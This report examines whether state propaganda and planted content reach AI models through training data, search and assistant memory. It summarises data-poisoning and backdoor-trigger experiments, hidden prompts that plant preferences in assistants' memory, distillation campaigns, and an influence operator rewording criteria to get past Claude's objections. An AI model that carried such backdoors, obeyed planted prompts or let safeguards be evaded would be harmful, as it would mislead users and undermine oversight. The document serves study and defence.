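A page in Common Crawl may never reach a model, because developers filter the archive first. Companies rarely publish their final datasets, so DFRLab looked for traces in a model instead. It used a base model, which has been trained to predict web text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. If a tester types the opening sentence of a known article and the model produces the rest almost word for word, the article was very probably in its training data, most likely many times.

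The lab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that Meta offers for download, on an RT article from January 2023 that promoted a Kremlin falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model completed the article nearly verbatim.

The lab could not meaningfully run this test on Pravda articles because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its content later. The audit therefore found Pravda pages in an archive and an RT article in a model, which readers could easily mistake for finding Pravda articles in a model. The lab also estimated that the model was about two generations behind the leading ones.

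The test failed on another Russian operation, Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had collected nearly 10,000 pages from Doppelgänger's outlet Reliable Russian News during 2023, yet the model could not reproduce any of the articles that the lab tried. DFRLab takes this as proof that a page can be in the archive without entering a model. Meta's filters may well have removed the pages, but the failed test is only weak evidence that they were absent from the training data. Models can recite only a small part of what they train on, mostly passages that appeared repeatedly, so a model could train on thousands of pages that each appeared once and be unable to recite any of them. A successful completion is strong evidence that the text was in the training data.

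The Chinese Glassbridge sites did worse because they load their articles with a script. Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages. Press releases on the same sites don't need the script, and the model could recite one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, also carried the release, so the model may have learned it elsewhere.

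### State media in training datasets

Openly state-run outlets have far more pages in training data than the Pravda site does. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a family of public datasets filtered from Common Crawl that developers can train on directly. They found 118 million state media articles, including 8.26 million English pages from Russian outlets. That is about 200 times the Pravda count, although FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so it may hold the same article several times.

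State media made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025, down from 0.36 percent in 2013. Over the same period, the share of those state media pages that came from outlets whose governments control their editorial line rose from 39 to 93 percent. Independent public broadcasters such as the BBC supplied the rest. Much of the rise came after late 2024, when the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold because publishers were telling crawlers to stay away. Broadcasters have good commercial reasons to keep AI companies out, but doing so leaves a larger share of the news in the dataset to state-controlled outlets such as RT.

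Part of the increase comes from the labeling. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the database they used reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America as government-controlled. With 2022 labels, the government-controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

State media make up a much larger share of the pages in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual dataset and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones. Controlled outlets produced a little under 60 percent of the state media pages in each language. A developer who wants a model to handle Uyghur has few other sources of text.

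A search by web address misses propaganda that other sites have copied. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for the wording instead in *State media control influences large language models*, the *Nature* study that NPR described in its audit of chatbots. They took 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to Chinese government scripts, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for the same five-word sequences in CulturaX, another public dataset derived largely from Common Crawl.

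About 3.1 million of the dataset's 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The rate was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, at 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a lab that excluded every official Chinese domain would have kept almost nine-tenths of them. Matching the text would catch more, but the lab would first need a collection of the propaganda, which it wouldn't have for a new covert campaign.

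Waight and colleagues also ran a completion test on commercial models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. They gave the models the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and checked whether the models produced nearly the same last ten words. The models did so for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The companies have since replaced the versions of GPT and Claude in the test.

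### How state media changes a model's answers

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13b, a small Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained versions of it further, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers on similar subjects and from the same years, or ordinary web pages. They then gave every version the same English-language training in following instructions.

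Almost 80 percent of the time, a model trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered Chinese-language questions about China's politics more favorably to the government than the original model did. The other two sets had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

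The comparison with unscripted state news separates the effect of the government's own wording from the effect of Chinese news in general. But the 6,400 figure does not apply to commercial models. The researchers point out that they trained their model on the propaganda last, and that the most recent text has an outsized effect on a model's weights. A commercial developer mixes such articles into trillions of words.

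The evidence on commercial models is indirect. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers so that raters could not tell which was which, and had nine people pick the more favorable one. The raters picked the answer to the Chinese version 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for other questions. The researchers then tested 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. The less free a country's press, the more questions in its language tended to produce answers favorable to its government.

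The researchers ran these tests between November 2023 and February 2025. They have since repeated some of them on newer models, and in an article for the political science site Good Authority they report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

The researchers acknowledge that the pattern across countries is a correlation, and state media might not be its only cause. People living under censorship may also write more favorably about their rulers, and models learn from their posts too. Still, the matched text, recited phrases and training experiment together are good evidence that state media is at least part of the explanation.

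Waight and colleagues think the Chinese state's influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional, a by-product of propaganda written for Chinese citizens. The state can also remove competing text, which no network of websites can do. TigerWeb, for example, can publish a million articles about Ukraine but cannot delete what Ukrainians and Western newspapers write.

Two other studies support the view that models pick up the slant of their training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares open datasets with the models trained on them and finds that their political stances are strongly correlated, even before chat training. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) further trained the same small model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia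 written by xAI's chatbot. In debates with simulated users, the Wikipedia version adopted left-leaning users' positions 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users' positions, while the Grokipedia version adopted right-leaning users' positions 1.2 points more often.

### The 250-document experiment

The best-known result about poisoning comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The researchers tested that assumption by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The largest was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments),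 and the smallest on about a twentieth as many.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. They intended the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The researchers also ran smaller tests on an existing model, using a trigger that switched the output from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

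So a larger dataset does not protect a model against this kind of attack, and it gives an attacker more places to plant documents. The experiment did not test whether 250 articles can change a model's answers about a war or a politician, and there are good reasons to doubt that they can. Readers could easily conclude otherwise, because DFRLab sums up the study by saying that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models.

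The trigger phrase has no meaning until the poisoned documents give it one. Nothing else in the dataset contradicts them, which is probably why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the clean text grows. A claim about the war in Ukraine competes with all the other training text about the war, and a larger dataset contains more of that text. 250 pages are not always enough, since the web has far more than 250 pages saying that the earth is flat and chatbots don't say it is.

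A backdoor is also of little use to a propagandist, who wants to change how a model answers ordinary questions from people who don't know the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, but they found that further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also do not know whether more complicated behavior requires more poisoned documents.

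The constant-number result might apply better to a data void. A dataset may contain almost nothing about our minister except the story of the imaginary villa, which makes the minister more like a trigger phrase than the war is. So 250 copies of the story might well be enough. This is a guess, since the experiments on beliefs described below used subjects that models know well.

### Experiments that plant beliefs

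In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did plant opinions that need no trigger. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights to prefer one product to a rival, or to make factual errors such as saying that California is larger than Texas. The bias was still measurable after chat training. But the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the 100 billion training tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents contained. The paper also reports success with 0.001 percent of the data, but for a gibberish backdoor, the only attack the researchers tried at lower rates.

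In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained existing models of up to 7 billion weights on thousands of statements about 52 simple facts, varying the share of statements that were false. For example, true statements said that hockey players hit a puck, and false ones said that they hit a ball. When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent, they did so 27 to 33 percent of the time. The rate passed 55 percent only when at least 90 percent of the statements were false. The paper's abstract says that poisoning of "50–100%" flips more than 55 percent of the answers, which overstates the effect at 50 percent.

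In this experiment, false statements had to heavily outnumber true ones to change the models' answers. The models had already learned the correct answers, which presumably made them harder to mislead, but a model would have little prior knowledge about a new rumor.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) includes a test of whether models discount text that looks fake. A Llama model rated many of the fabricated documents as very likely machine-written, yet it adopted their claims when the researchers trained it on them. A model trained on text from the Pravda sites may therefore adopt their claims despite the clumsy automatic translations.

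Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) came closest to directly testing the 250-article claim in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained small models on web text that included planted passages favoring one of two well-known companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the lowest rate, 0.001 percent of the training text, their largest model (1.3 billion weights) was trained on about 520,000 tokens of planted text, compared with about 420,000 in the backdoor experiment's 250 documents.

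After training on planted text equivalent to a few hundred articles, the base model preferred the favored company in 63.7 percent of the comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After chat training, the figures were 53.6 and 51.3 percent. A hundred times as much planted text raised the base model's preference by 19 points and the chat version's by less than 3.

In a simulation by the same researchers, about 4 percent of the passages they inserted into other people's web pages survived text extraction and a set of filters published by one open model's developers. Genuine text in the same places survived at a similar rate, so the filters selected for page quality regardless of whether a passage was planted. Other developers' filters may behave differently.

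### Whether later training removes the effect

Graf and colleagues found that the effect of planted text fades faster in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after chat training, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Zhang and colleagues saw a consistent bias survive in models up to five times larger. Both studies tested poisoning 0.1 percent of the data, but they used different planted texts and chat training, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a commercial model. The models in both studies are also tiny by current standards.

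Chat training does not erase everything a model learned before it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a model trained on extra text about AI systems that behave well. After chat training, that model gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a model trained on ordinary web text. A model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that chat training can more easily correct a bad habit that the model has already learned to recognize. That may not help with the villa, because chat training is unlikely to mention it.

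Training can also leave a slant inside a model while removing it from the model's answers. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a model before and after the training meant to make its answers safe and balanced. When the researchers adjusted the parts of the model that represent partisan ideas, its internal partisan score moved by the same amount in both versions. The earlier version's text became noticeably partisan, but the later version's stayed informative and neutral. An auditor who read only the later version's answers would miss the slant. Whether further training could make the slant visible again matters to companies that customize open models.

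Removing the text before training avoids the problem, and the developers of *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) report doing so for Russian state propaganda.

### Four separate claims

The claim that Russia has poisoned AI training data could mean that Russian propaganda is in a dataset, that a model can recite it, that it changed the model's answers, or that the change survived later training and reaches users. Each meaning requires its own evidence. The RT article on biological laboratories was in Common Crawl and Llama could recite it, but nobody has shown that it changed Llama's answers about such laboratories. A model can also pick up a slant from many differently worded texts that lean the same way, even if it cannot recite any of them.

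| Claim | Evidence it needs | Chinese state media | Pravda network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The text is in data that a developer used | Found in public datasets built for training | Found in Common Crawl, not yet in any model's training data |
| Memorization | A model completes passages it has no other way of knowing | Commercial models completed 3 to 10 percent of typical phrases | No meaningful test so far |
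| Influence on answers | Models trained with and without the text answer differently | Shown in a small open model; consistent with the answers of commercial ones | No evidence |
| Lasting effect | The difference remains after chat training | Remained after basic instruction training in the small model | No evidence |

The cells for Pravda are empty as much for lack of tests as for lack of effects. DFRLab could repeat its completion test on Pravda articles using a base model with training data from 2025. To measure influence, a research group could train two copies of a small open model on the same crawl, with the Pravda pages removed for one copy, and ask both about stories that only Pravda carried. If the two models' answers matched both before and after chat training, that would be good evidence that Pravda's pages have little influence through training data, at least in models of that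 size. A lab could run the same comparison on its own data, with its own filters.

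## What labs disclose about manipulation of their own models

A lab can search its own training data and retrieval logs, so it could answer many questions that outside researchers can't. But the labs' threat reports mostly cover what customers do with the models. None of the seven harm areas in Anthropic's September 2026 report covers attempts to change what Claude learns or answers. OpenAI's 2026 reports, including the June one on AI debates and the October one on false fronts, focus on people who used ChatGPT.

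The August report on the International Burke Institute came closest to the subject. OpenAI thought the institute's small audience mattered less than the operators' creation of a credible-looking source that could disguise where claims came from and that they could expand later. Such a source might mislead a chatbot as easily as a reader. But OpenAI did not report whether ChatGPT had ever cited the institute's website or whether the site's pages had entered any training dataset. After the bans, the Council on Foreign Relations found the site still online and publishing, so crawlers could continue to collect its pages.

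Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes AI as both a tool for attackers and "a high-value target for attacks". The attacks on AI that its summary describes are break-ins. A group called TeamPCP targeted software that AI systems depend on, then tried to move into the victims' wider networks to deploy ransomware or extort money. Such an attack can be very damaging, but it does not change a model's answers on political subjects.

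The Reporters Without Borders tests reported by The Insider offer some evidence about Meta, xAI and Mistral, because their chatbots handled requests for sanctioned Russian outlets differently. The tests could not show whether any of the three looks for outlets that hide their identity.

### Microsoft's research on assistants' memory

In February 2026 Microsoft published a count of attempts to manipulate AI assistants, including other companies' assistants. In these attempts, companies hid instructions behind web page buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". This works because most major assistants let a link carry a prewritten prompt, so clicking the button opens the assistant with the prompt already in the input box. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may favor the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

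Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found about 50 different prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts inserted a whole sales pitch. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that only require a site owner to install a plugin. Promoters advertise one of these tools, a software package called CiteMET, as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

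The figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants stored the instructions. It found that success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported. The warning to readers that their assistant "may already be compromised" therefore goes further than the data. The researchers probably undercounted the attempts, though, because most such buttons are on web pages and never pass through email.

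Microsoft found no political operators using the technique, though nothing about it would prevent them from doing so. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that treats one outlet as the most reliable and takes all its headlines from that outlet. It also warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust the comments strangers leave there.

Copilot's defenses include filters for known patterns of planted instructions and a separation between the user's instructions and outside content. The separation should work well against an instruction buried in a document, but probably less well against links that carry a prompt, because the prompt arrives in the user's own input box.

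Microsoft's researchers could read the sender's intent because the link contains the instruction in plain text. A lab looking for planted articles would not have that advantage. Microsoft also published its search queries so that customers can look for the same links in their own email and chat messages.

### Policies, system cards and replies to the press

Google has a written rule against manipulating AI answers. Gizmodo reports that Google's definition of search spam did not mention AI until May 15, 2026. It now includes any deceptive technique for "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google may act against sites that use such tactics to appear in the AI summaries above its search results or in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

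The older rules now apply to AI answers as well. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, they include bans on buying links or creating them automatically to make a site look more important than it is. They also cover cloaking, which means showing search engines different content from what human visitors see. Google and Microsoft's Bing had already warned in February 2026 that special pages written for AI crawlers count as cloaking.

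The rule sensibly targets deception rather than slant, but it leaves hard cases. The Hanover Institute showed people and machines the same reports, so the ban on cloaking might not apply. The deception was that the institute was invented, and Google would have to decide whether a false identity is a spam technique. The rule also does not cover the separate Gemini app, only Google Search. The policy states what Google forbids, but not how often Google has enforced it or whether it has ever done so against a political campaign.

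The system cards that labs publish with new models typically include a few general sentences on how the lab filtered its training data. They mention steps such as removing duplicates and low-quality pages but do not name the excluded sites, so a reader cannot tell whether the Pravda pages stayed in. The developers of TildeOpen, by contrast, stated that they had removed Russian state propaganda, so a lab can disclose this much without publishing its dataset.

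Companies also comment when auditors or reporters bring them a bad result. Odessa Journal reports OpenAI's response to an audit that was probably ISD's study of four chatbots. OpenAI said it was taking steps to stop ChatGPT from spreading false content, and that part of the problem came from internet search results, not from manipulation of the model. The distinction is technically sound and fits ISD's findings, but OpenAI is still responsible because it chooses which search results ChatGPT uses. *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) found that OpenAI's in-house search index serves licensed and unlicensed sites alike. An index open to small publishers is good for the web, but it is also open to new propaganda sites.

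After the Reporters Without Borders tests, OpenAI said it would "look more closely" at the findings. Bing and Google made corrections after NPR's audit. These responses show that companies react when someone points out a bad answer, but not that they looked for the people who planted the claims.

### Distillation as a comparison

Labs do investigate one kind of attack on their models, illicit distillation, in great detail. Distillation means training one model on another's output, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls it illicit when somebody does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission, to copy a model's capabilities. Since its first disclosure in February 2026, Anthropic has attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese labs and published figures for five.

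| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The labs mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. Alibaba made Claude include its reasoning in the visible reply by adding a fixed prompt to each request. At the peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off its answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training.

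Google reported a smaller case in February 2026. It says the practice violates its terms of service and that it disrupted several attempts. One of them involved more than 100,000 prompts, according to TechInformed, and SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google recognized that campaign in real time.

Distillation is much easier for a lab to see than a planted article, which enters the crawl as one page among billions. Every exchange passes through an account on the lab's own service and leaves the same records as any other customer's. The copier also needs a great many exchanges, and the volume attracts attention. Anthropic looks for account details typical of the proxy services that resell access to Claude, then tries to tie a whole cluster of accounts to one organization so that it can ban them together. It also trains classifiers to recognize prompts designed to extract reasoning. Anthropic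 counted more than twelve thousand requests from one Chinese lab, each using a different technique to learn which would work.

Even with distillation, Anthropic sees less when the traffic goes through a third party. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic may have found out because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. The Chinese official exposed himself in a similar way, by asking ChatGPT to edit his reports.

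A rival that copies Claude's abilities cheaply can take Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to pay investigators to find it. If Claude repeats a planted false story about a minister's villa, the harm falls on the minister and the people who believe the story, and Anthropic's reputation suffers only if somebody notices. A lab's commercial incentive to look for planted content is therefore fairly weak until a journalist or an auditor publishes an example.

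### What a lab could find in its own records

A lab would need different signals to detect planted content, and the campaigns that outsiders have exposed suggest several. It could start by recording when its crawler first reached each domain, then grouping new domains that share a hosting provider, page template or registration date. The network the French agency exposed would have stood out because its domains shared hosting and had clustered registration dates.

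Near-duplicate text is another signal. Software can break each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words and count how many runs two pages share. If two unrelated local news sites have 90 of 100 runs in common, one probably copied the other or both copied a third. Many developers already make such comparisons to delete duplicates from their training data. But if they keep no record of which sites carried the text and when, they lose the most useful evidence. Keeping that record would be inexpensive. Translated copies are harder to detect. The Pravda network translates what it copies, so a lab would have to compare meaning as well as words.

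A lab could use its retrieval logs to find which planted pages reach users. Suppose a chatbot searches the web for 1,000 questions about our minister in one month, and 700 of the answers cite one of four sites that the lab first crawled six weeks ago. If sites that new normally supply 5 percent of the citations for politicians of similar rank, someone should read the four sites. The lab can compute these shares from citation counts by domain and subject, without anyone reading individual users' conversations.

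All of these signals have innocent causes, and each would miss some known campaigns.

| Signal | Would probably flag | Would probably miss | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many related domains appear together | The French agency's sites | The Hanover Institute, a single site | A publisher launches local editions |
| Unrelated sites carry nearly the same text | The Pravda network; the Burke Institute's copied papers | The Hanover Institute's newly written reports | Newspapers reprint a news agency's story |
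| Citations concentrate on young sites | The Hanover Institute, once users asked about its subjects | Iranian articles in established outlets | A new outlet breaks a story |

People who plant content tend to check whether it worked, which could leave traces in the lab's account records. Piro, for instance, presumably asked chatbots many questions while working out how they build their answers. An account that asks the same question about Gaza every morning and follows the links to one new website may belong to the site's owner, but it could just as easily belong to an auditor or a publicist. This signal would therefore be useful mainly in combination with the others.

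### Evidence that labs look for planted content

There is little public evidence that labs search for manipulation of their own models. Microsoft's research covers memory, and Google's spam rule implies that its search staff look for manipulation but does not include their findings. Anthropic does not mention searching its own data for the domains in its influence cases.

The audits are hard to interpret on this point. Pravda links were rare in the answers ISD examined, and Copilot supplied nearly all of those that Alyukov and colleagues found. The other companies may have quietly excluded the domains, or their search systems may have ranked the sites too low to be chosen. Nobody outside the companies can tell which, because the sites would be missing from the answers either way.

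However, outsiders have found traffic that the labs' own systems helped create. The Ukrainian news outlet Espreso reports an analysis that found chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last quarter of 2025. The visits came from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Mistral, among others. This was a small fraction of the traffic to the major Russian outlets, and some of the visitors may have asked for RT by name. The figure also leaves out people who read an answer based on one of the sites but did not click. The labs have better data, since they can count the links their chatbots displayed as well as those that users followed. They could also separate people who asked for RT from people who asked a general question about Ukraine.

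### Why labs may stay silent

A lab might fear that disclosure would help propagandists evade detection. If a lab explained that it distrusts domains less than six months old, propagandists would register domains early and wait. This risk is probably greater for planted content than for account misuse, because a new domain is cheaper than a new network of fraudulent accounts. But labs already accept a similar risk elsewhere. Microsoft published the exact keywords it searched for, and Anthropic described how it recognizes distillation. A lab could also publish its results while keeping its thresholds secret. Exposure also does not always make an operation hide. The Pravda network added many more sites after VIGINUM exposed it.

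Labs probably also withhold this information for commercial reasons. Training data and search ranking are among a lab's most valuable assets, and a detailed list of sources could attract copyright claims. These concerns justify withholding the dataset, but they hardly justify withholding the number of domains the lab excluded for deception, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from it.

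The most serious reason labs keep quiet is that they do not want to judge political content. Excluding RT in Europe is easy to defend because the EU has sanctioned it. Excluding Parscale's openly sponsored websites, or Al Jazeera, would bring accusations of censorship from one side or the other. Yet a lab cannot avoid the judgment by keeping quiet, since its filters and search ranking already favor some sources over others. It can make the judgment easier to defend by basing it on conduct, such as hiding an owner, copying articles or inventing an institute. Labs already make similar judgments in their influence cases.

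Critics suspect that labs prefer to disclose findings that make them look good. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's threat reports as quarterly self-assessments that cast the company "as the victim and the hero". Reports of distillation fit that role, but a report that a chatbot had repeated a planted story to thousands of people would not, because the company's own product would have delivered the propaganda. No public document shows that any lab has withheld a finding for this reason. A lab that has published nothing may have looked and found nothing, or may never have looked.

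A small addition to the existing reports would distinguish between these possibilities. When a lab publishes the domains of an influence operation, it could also report how many pages from those domains its crawler had collected and how many times its chatbot had cited them. Anthropic could do this for the French network, and OpenAI for the Burke Institute, by searching for domain names they already have.

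## How labs share findings with governments, platforms and researchers

Labs, platforms and journalists each see only part of an operation, so they have to share evidence. In two recent cases the first tip came from outside the lab, and both cases show what each side could and could not see.

### Operation "No Bell"

The February 2026 case that OpenAI named "No Bell" began with a lead from Meta, though OpenAI does not describe what the lead contained. The operation ran Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. Facebook publicly shows the locations of some Pages' administrators, and for a few of these Pages they included Russia and Ukraine. The Page Kenya Watchtower was originally named "Farmtown5", which suggested that the operators had acquired it from an unrelated supplier.

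OpenAI traced posts on the Pages to a single ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose history included details not visible on Facebook. The user wrote mostly in English but sometimes pasted Russian-language instructions from a manager, including edits and detailed feedback on drafts. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the purpose was to antagonize President Trump's team, and OpenAI named the operation after this aim.

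The account also led OpenAI from Facebook to long articles on African news sites. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, which appears on 53 articles. Godsin supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen, but the newsletter Africa Confidential had already reported that no such person existed. OpenAI searched Norway's national research repository and the university's library, found no trace of him, and matched a photo of "Godsin" to the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

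OpenAI banned the account and Meta banned the Pages, the largest of which had about 3,000 followers. The articles mattered more because they were the reason for the operation's Category Four rating, but OpenAI does not mention contacting the newspapers that published them, such as South Africa's Sunday Independent.

Google may also have had evidence, because the user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Gemini. The user also had ChatGPT modify a picture that seemed to come from Gemini, and the picture then appeared on another Kenyan Page. OpenAI doesn't say whether it told Google.

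### The radio station in Bangui

In the Central African Republic, outsiders knew a good deal before the lab did. According to All Eyes on Wagner (2026), the Wagner Group set up and funded Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, in 2017. In May 2024 the station published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American NGO, under a headline calling him an American spy, and other media in the region repeated the accusation. Leaked documents from Politology, the former Wagner influence branch, contradict the station's account. The African newspaper The Continent obtained the 1,400 pages and shared them with other outlets.

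Forbidden Stories, which also worked on the leak, reports that the documents describe the station as a key player in Russia's campaign in the country. They also show that the wider network often spent more than $300,000 a month placing articles, paying up to $600 in Benin and $2,500 in Argentina. The station had dismissed an earlier investigation by the group as "false allegations".

INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project tipped off Anthropic, which found a Claude account run by a Russian speaker in Bangui. The account revealed the daily work behind the budgets and plans in the leak. The operator supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts meant to sound like a local journalist's. The operator also had Claude write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude helped score staff articles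 and recommend whom to fire. When it objected to the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the criteria but renamed them in neutral terms.

Beyond radio, the operator kept files on opposition politicians and forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defense ministry. Claude refused to name real people as militants, which would have exposed them to action by the security forces, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The Figueira story illustrates what such an accusation can do.

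Anthropic credits the researchers with helping to start its review and with independently confirming who the people were. It concluded that the operator was probably Politology's local media coordinator. The two sets of evidence support each other well, but not quite as well as if each side had found the station separately, because the tip told Anthropic where to look.

Anthropic removed the account and the organization behind it but could do nothing about the station, which broadcasts on FM and supplied other local outlets. The researchers gained public confirmation from a company that could read the operator's instructions, which a leak may not include.

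### What labs pass on

Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The individual cases are more specific, and they vary.

| Case | Source of the lead | What the lab reports passing on |
|---|---|---|
| "No Bell" (OpenAI) | Meta | Published findings only |
| Central African Republic (Anthropic) | INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner | A published list of associated outlets |
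| Kenyan tweets (Anthropic) | OpenAI | Published findings only |
| French advertising agency (Anthropic) | Its own investigation | Sample domains and a shared deployment identifier, with the full list available separately |
| Russian state media and Iranian bodies (Anthropic) | Its own detections and investigations | Indicators, to industry and research partners |
| Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Its own investigation of social media posts | Published findings only |
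| "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" (OpenAI) | None stated | Information on both, to the relevant authorities |

The table probably understates how much was shared. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic mentions giving indicators to the platforms "as in the other operations described here", which suggests that it did so in more cases than the separate write-ups record.

The Kenyan case shows why rival labs bother to warn one another. Otherwise a ban by one lab only sends the customer to another.

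Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said in October it had informed the relevant authorities, but the statement does not identify them. The Russian operation touched Peru, Argentina, Bolivia and Poland, and officials in any of them might have wanted to know. OpenAI also did not publicly name the outlets that had run the Iranian articles, but reporters identified some of them within a day. Huo relays NBC's finding that Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. The site has since removed their author pages. Posts by one of the personas stayed up in the community section of Daily Kos, although its rules forbid impersonation, so some of the planted text remained online for crawlers to collect even after a public report and press calls.

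The same companies share leads about fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI later passed further signals to other companies and to the authorities. Police can act on reports of scams more easily than on reports of influence campaigns, because stealing money is a crime nearly everywhere, while publishing a slanted article under an invented name often breaks no law.

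### Standing channels and their scope

All of these exchanges were ad hoc. Several standing bodies exist or are planned, but governments and companies designed them mainly for other threats.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to advanced AI. The Forum focuses mainly on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and on serious cyberattacks. The agreement doesn't clearly cover writing propaganda with a chatbot, but it might cover poisoning a model's training data, since that attacks the model itself. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to exchange information about distillation by Chinese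 competitors, so members can choose to share information about new kinds of threats.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already use such centers to warn one another about attacks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the new one, which would circulate "AI-security threat information" among operators of critical infrastructure. That description would cover a poisoned model in a power company's control room but not a chatbot that repeats a false story about a minister. The omission of misinformation is probably deliberate, since the same plan directed NIST, the US standards agency, to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk.

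In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its instructions mention "malign foreign influence" only in connection with the use of adversaries' AI systems. CAISI accordingly tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and found that they echoed inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with. The instructions do not cover the reverse case, in which foreign content changes an American model's answers.

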